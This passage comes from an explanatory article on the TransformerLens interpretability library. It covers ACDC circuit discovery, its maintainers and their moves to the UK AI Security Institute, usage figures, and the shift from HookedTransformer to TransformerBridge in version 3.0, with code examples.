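        increase = KL(model, H without w → v) − KL(model, H)
        if increase < τ, delete w → v from H
```

When an edge is deleted, v receives w's activation from the corrupted prompt instead of the normal one. KL divergence measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's, and is zero when they match. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.10. An edge is deleted if removing it raises the divergence to 0.12, but kept if removing it raises the divergence to 0.31. The test applies to one edge at a time, so many small increases can still add up.

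The best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the about 32,000 edges in the model's graph, or 0.2 per cent. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. Testing each edge of this graph once takes about 32,000 runs, while Nanda's demonstration of patching took 204.

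*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, overstates ACDC's success in crediting it with rediscovering complete circuits for this task and the John-and-Mary one. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. On the John-and-Mary task, it found them only at very small thresholds, and not at all when it optimised the logit difference. Results also varied with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. On two toy models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. For the language models, its results were compared with circuits that people had worked out, which probably contain mistakes.

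TransformerLens suits this kind of work because the algorithm consists almost entirely of caching activations from one prompt and inserting them into a run on another. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's circuit for Python docstrings, also in the gallery, was one of ACDC's test cases. Some users also worked on the library's code, including Conmy and Connor Kissane, who both contributed to later 1.x releases. Kissane's replication of induction-head research is among the user examples.

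### Teaching

Many newcomers learn the library through ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI alignment. McDougall wrote its interpretability tutorials in TransformerLens, with exercises and solutions. According to the TransformerLens README, students can build GPT-2 from scratch, learn the library by studying induction heads, and replicate the research on the John-and-Mary circuit. In a comment supporting a grant for the library's upkeep on the funding site Manifund, McDougall called TransformerLens "invaluable to the creation of ARENA".

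### Tools from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic released open-source tools for producing attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features influence one another and its output. Researchers can display the graphs, then change a feature's value to test whether the model responds as the graph predicts. Anthropic had already used the tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The underlying library, circuit-tracer, originally built its models on HookedTransformer. Prisma, a 2025 toolkit for vision models, has an interface similar to HookedTransformer's, with a HookedViT class and its own `run_with_cache`.

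Other tools address the library's main limitation, its need for a separate implementation of every architecture. Clément Dumas's package nnterp keeps the original Hugging Face models and gives their parts consistent names (PyPI, *nnterp*). TransformerLens adopted the same principle in version 3.0. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) called adding models the biggest "pain point" of the earlier versions. The new version's TransformerBridge needs only an adapter for each architecture, which maps the parts of the Hugging Face model to common names. It launched in April 2026 with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from about 200 models in version 2. The new version also has preliminary support for Mamba, a design without attention heads. For Mamba-2, it can compute a matrix that researchers can compare with a transformer's attention patterns.

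People repeating older studies may get different intermediate values, because the bridge leaves weights unprocessed unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Results had already changed between versions of the library. Zeroing head 8 in layer 0 raises the loss to 4.117 in the early copy of Nanda's demo and to 5.453 in the current one. Neither notebook includes an explanation for the difference.

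### How widely people use them

The security company Snyk counted 90 contributors to TransformerLens in September 2024, and the package index DepScope recorded 19,350 downloads a week in April 2026. The table sets these beside other dated figures. (Stars are bookmarks by GitHub users.)

| Date | Package | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Sparse Autoencoder | 132 stars, 31 forks | Ecosyste.ms |
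| September 2024 | TransformerLens | 1,418 stars, 273 forks, 90 contributors | Snyk |
| March 2025 | CircuitsVis | 235 stars, 35 forks | Ecosyste.ms |
| 2025 | TransformerLens | Over 500 public repositories depend on it | Manifund |
| April 2026 | TransformerLens | 19,350 downloads a week | DepScope |

The count of 500 repositories comes from Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who also commented in support of the grant. Ali's examples included code from Meta's research division, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because an automated test may install the package on every run, while a researcher may install it once and use it for months. The TransformerLens figures all cover the whole project, which Nanda started and dozens of people have extended, so they can't show how much of its use is due to Cooney.

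## Who maintained the library before and after Cooney joined the AI Security Institute

The project's own documents name three people as maintainers of TransformerLens after Nanda. Cooney is not one of them.

| Date | Maintainer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Joseph Bloom | README for 1.4.0 |
| Between July and November 2023 | Joseph Bloom | README for 1.6.1 |
| From April 2024 | Bryce Meyer, primary maintainer | Announcement of 2.0 |
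| From February 2026 | Jonah Larson, primary maintainer | Announcement of 3.0 |
| 2026 | Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson | README for 3.x |

TransformerLens had two maintainers at some point, probably in 2023. In *joseph bloom*, an undated Manifund profile, Bloom claims to be "one of two current maintainers" but doesn't name the other. The README for TransformerLens 1.6.1 lists only Bloom, but the project's READMEs are unreliable on who maintained it. The 2026 README lists Meyer and Larson as maintainers at the top but only Meyer in the credits further down, and its suggested citation is still to Nanda and Bloom, as it was in 2023.

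The second maintainer could have been Cooney, who had worked on the library's packaging and written CircuitsVis, or Nanda, whose GitHub account still hosted the code at version 1.6.1 and who wrote much of that version's README in the first person. Cooney's biographies don't settle the matter. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* describes Bloom as "previously the maintainer" of TransformerLens, while Cooney's MATS profile has nothing similar. That omission is weak evidence, because the profile also leaves out CircuitsVis, which Cooney certainly wrote.

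### Two moves to the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI systems, lists Cooney as Head of Autonomous Systems & Control. It doesn't give a start date, but other sources narrow it down.

Cooney was still involved in interpretability research in August 2023. In a report on the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work among other things, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list a $48,084 grant that month to Bilal Chughtai. He was to work with Cooney, under Nanda's supervision, on how attention heads share tasks. AISI didn't exist until later that year. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The speaker list for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity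 and Skills Conference 2024* gives Cooney's position as Head of Autonomous Systems at AISI.

Cooney therefore joined between November 2023 and some point in 2024. His last known change to TransformerLens, the configuration clean-up in version 1.12.0, came out on 11 December 2023, so he may have written it before or after joining.

Bloom also moved to AISI, but well after handing over the library. In January 2025, nine months after Meyer took over, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed Bloom at Decode Research, an organisation he had co-founded to build tools for AI safety researchers. By July he was at AISI, where he and Cooney introduced an update from the White Box Control team. An excerpt of their introduction appears in Black's *sid black*, an author page on the forum LessWrong, and the list of posts in Bloom's *joseph bloom*,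 on a mirror of the forum, dates the update to 10 July 2025. Bloom now heads AISI's Model Transparency team.

Neither Cooney's move nor Bloom's explains the change of maintainer in 2024. Bloom's came too late, and according to Meyer, Bloom rather than Cooney looked for a successor. Meyer doesn't give Bloom's reasons, but around the start of 2024 Bloom had told funders that he was switching to sparse autoencoders and had built his own library for training them.

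### The backlog and the refactor

Meyer had almost 15 years of experience as a software engineer and no background in research. He had received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2023 to build interpretability tools, according to Zhang and colleagues. Bloom approached him at the end of March 2024, and he began working part-time in early April.

Many pull requests had been waiting a long time for an answer. In Meyer's first month, he and the contributors dealt with all of them, merging around 30 from about 20 people. The release notes support this account. Safety's copy of the notes for 1.16.0, from 28 April 2024, includes #465, by VasilGeorgiev39, which added an option to `run_with_cache` to save memory by storing activations at selected token positions only. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, and Cooney's clean-up, #463, came out in December, so #465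 had probably waited about four months. Many reported bugs and requests were still open when Meyer announced version 2.0.

The largest change to the code in 2.0 was to a file called components.py, which held the parts of the model, such as the attention and MLP classes. It had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and 18 classes, arranged roughly by how much each depended on the others. Meyer gave every class its own file in a folder called components. Python can treat a folder like this as a single module, so existing code such as the following still worked:

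```python
from transformer_lens.components import MLP
```

After the split, contributors could find a class easily, but the classes worked as before, so the single implementation still needed all its settings for different model families.

Meyer also split the existing unit tests into unit tests and integration tests. A unit test checks one function, with stand-ins for any other code or outside service it uses. Many of the existing tests ran several parts of the library together, so Meyer relabelled them as integration tests. If an integration test fails while every unit test passes, the fault probably lies in how the parts interact or in something outside the library.

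Version 2.0 also removed the sparse autoencoder class, HookedSAETransformer, which had been in the library for about a month. Meyer directed its users to Bloom's package SAELens, which took over the feature.

### From a roadmap idea to a funded project

Users often complained to Meyer that TransformerLens didn't support the model they wanted to study. The 2.0 announcement set out three possible remedies. The library could wrap models from Hugging Face, let people publish support for new models as separate plugins, or keep its own implementation but assemble each model's settings from reusable pieces. Meyer thought it "very likely" that none of these would be the answer, but the wrapper became TransformerBridge.

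Meanwhile, contributors kept adding models by hand. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, thisnick fixed support for Llama 3.3 70B in version 2.15.0, and degenfabian extended support for BERT, an older Google model. Version 2.14.0 improved the library's experimental support for running a model on several graphics processors.

Meyer sought funding for the wrapper on Manifund in 2025, when he already had a working proof of concept. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would keep Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the first two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens but hadn't been involved "for a while".

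The two months were meant to produce a test version. Meyer later reported that one was out and that funding for full-time work was secured until the end of the year. The test version covered about 90 per cent of what people did with version 2, and he decided to delay the official release until it covered everything.

Meyer then had to step back, and Larson, a former colleague who had spent a decade developing business software, finished the work. Larson began contributing in autumn 2025, became primary maintainer in February 2026 and released 3.0 on 17 April. He gave Meyer most of the credit for the new design.

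### How TransformerBridge works

HookedTransformer copies a model's weights into TransformerLens's own code. TransformerBridge leaves both the weights and the code as they are on Hugging Face and adds hook points around them. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, a bridge consists of a model, an architecture adapter and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It works as follows:

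1. Hugging Face's library builds the model with its own code and loads the published weights.
2. TransformerLens selects the adapter for that architecture. The adapter maps the model's parts to a few general components: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and blocks (layers).
3. The bridge wraps these components and gives them hook points with uniform names, `hook_in` for what enters a component and `hook_out` for what leaves it.
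4. When the user runs the model, Hugging Face's code does the calculations. At each hook point, the user's function can read the activation or replace it.

The adapter is necessary because Hugging Face models don't share a naming scheme. According to the PyPI page for nnterp, GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama keeps them under `model.layers`. The bridge maps both to `blocks`, so `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream entering layer 5 in either model. It also presents attention weights in HookedTransformer's layout, with a separate axis for heads.

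The John-and-Mary patch from Nanda's demo needs few changes. The `patch` function stays the same, and the rest becomes:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

_, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)
patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompt,
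    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", patch)],
)
```

The old name `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` also works because the bridge maps old names to their replacements. An example in the TransformerLens source code maps `blocks.0.hook_q`, the queries in the first layer, to `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`.

### How much more it supports

Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of 2.0, according to Larson. The number of individual models rose much more, to about 9,000, because one adapter can work with every Hugging Face model that has the same architecture, including the many versions that users have retrained.

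Nobody has tested all 9,000 models. A bridge runs the original model's code, but an adapter can still connect a part wrongly, so the project runs checks that compare the bridge's output with the original model's. It publishes a table of the models that have passed. The checks don't yet cover Mamba because they are written for models built like transformers. The project tests its two Mamba adapters separately, with 81 tests.

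### What changed for users

| | HookedTransformer in 2.x | TransformerBridge in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading call | `from_pretrained("gpt2")` | `boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")` |
| Weights after loading | Processed | As published |
| Residual stream entering layer 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` (old name also works) |
| Several graphics processors | `n_devices` | No equivalent yet |
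| Python 3.8 and 3.9 | Supported | Not supported |

The TransformerLens migration guide calls optional weight processing the biggest change in behaviour. Researchers can restore the old processing with `enable_compatibility_mode()` if their experiment needs it.

The patch above should restore the same share of the clean behaviour with or without processing, apart from rounding. The patch copies a whole residual-stream vector, and processing only removes that vector's mean, which the model's normalisation steps discard anyway. Processing also shifts all the logits at a position equally, so the difference between the "John" and "Mary" logits stays the same.

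Zeroing a head's value vectors is different, because processing moves their bias out of the head and into the layer. Suppose one entry of a value vector is 1.0, of which 0.8 depends on the input and 0.2 is bias:

```
                      in the head    in the layer's bias    removed by zeroing
As published          0.8 + 0.2      0                      1.0
Compatibility mode    0.8            0.2                    0.8
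```

The same line of code therefore removes more from the unprocessed model. Someone who moves an old notebook to the bridge without calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` could get a different loss from the same experiment, with no error message. The guide also recommends compatibility mode for direct logit attribution, a method that measures how much each component adds directly to a token's logit.

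The lack of an equivalent to `n_devices` mainly affects people who study models too big for one processor. Larson expected to add support for loading models across several devices within about three months of the release. He also removed `first_n_layers`, which loaded only the early part of a model, and asked anyone who relied on it to get in touch.

Existing HookedTransformer code continues to run throughout the 3.x releases. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* has a warning that the next major version will remove the class. Larson said the project intends to remove it but hadn't made the decision official.

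### What changed for contributors

The move from Poetry to uv affects only people who work on the library's code. Contributors with an older copy have to delete its virtual environment (the folder of installed packages), install uv and run `uv sync`. Larson's stated reasons for the move were faster installation and more predictable lock files.

Adding a model now means writing an adapter and passing the checks against Hugging Face. Larson was also building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft an adapter from an architecture's Hugging Face identifier, and hoped eventually to automate the whole process.

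The package index DepScope lists a later release, 3.1.0, which under semantic versioning shouldn't break code written for 3.0.
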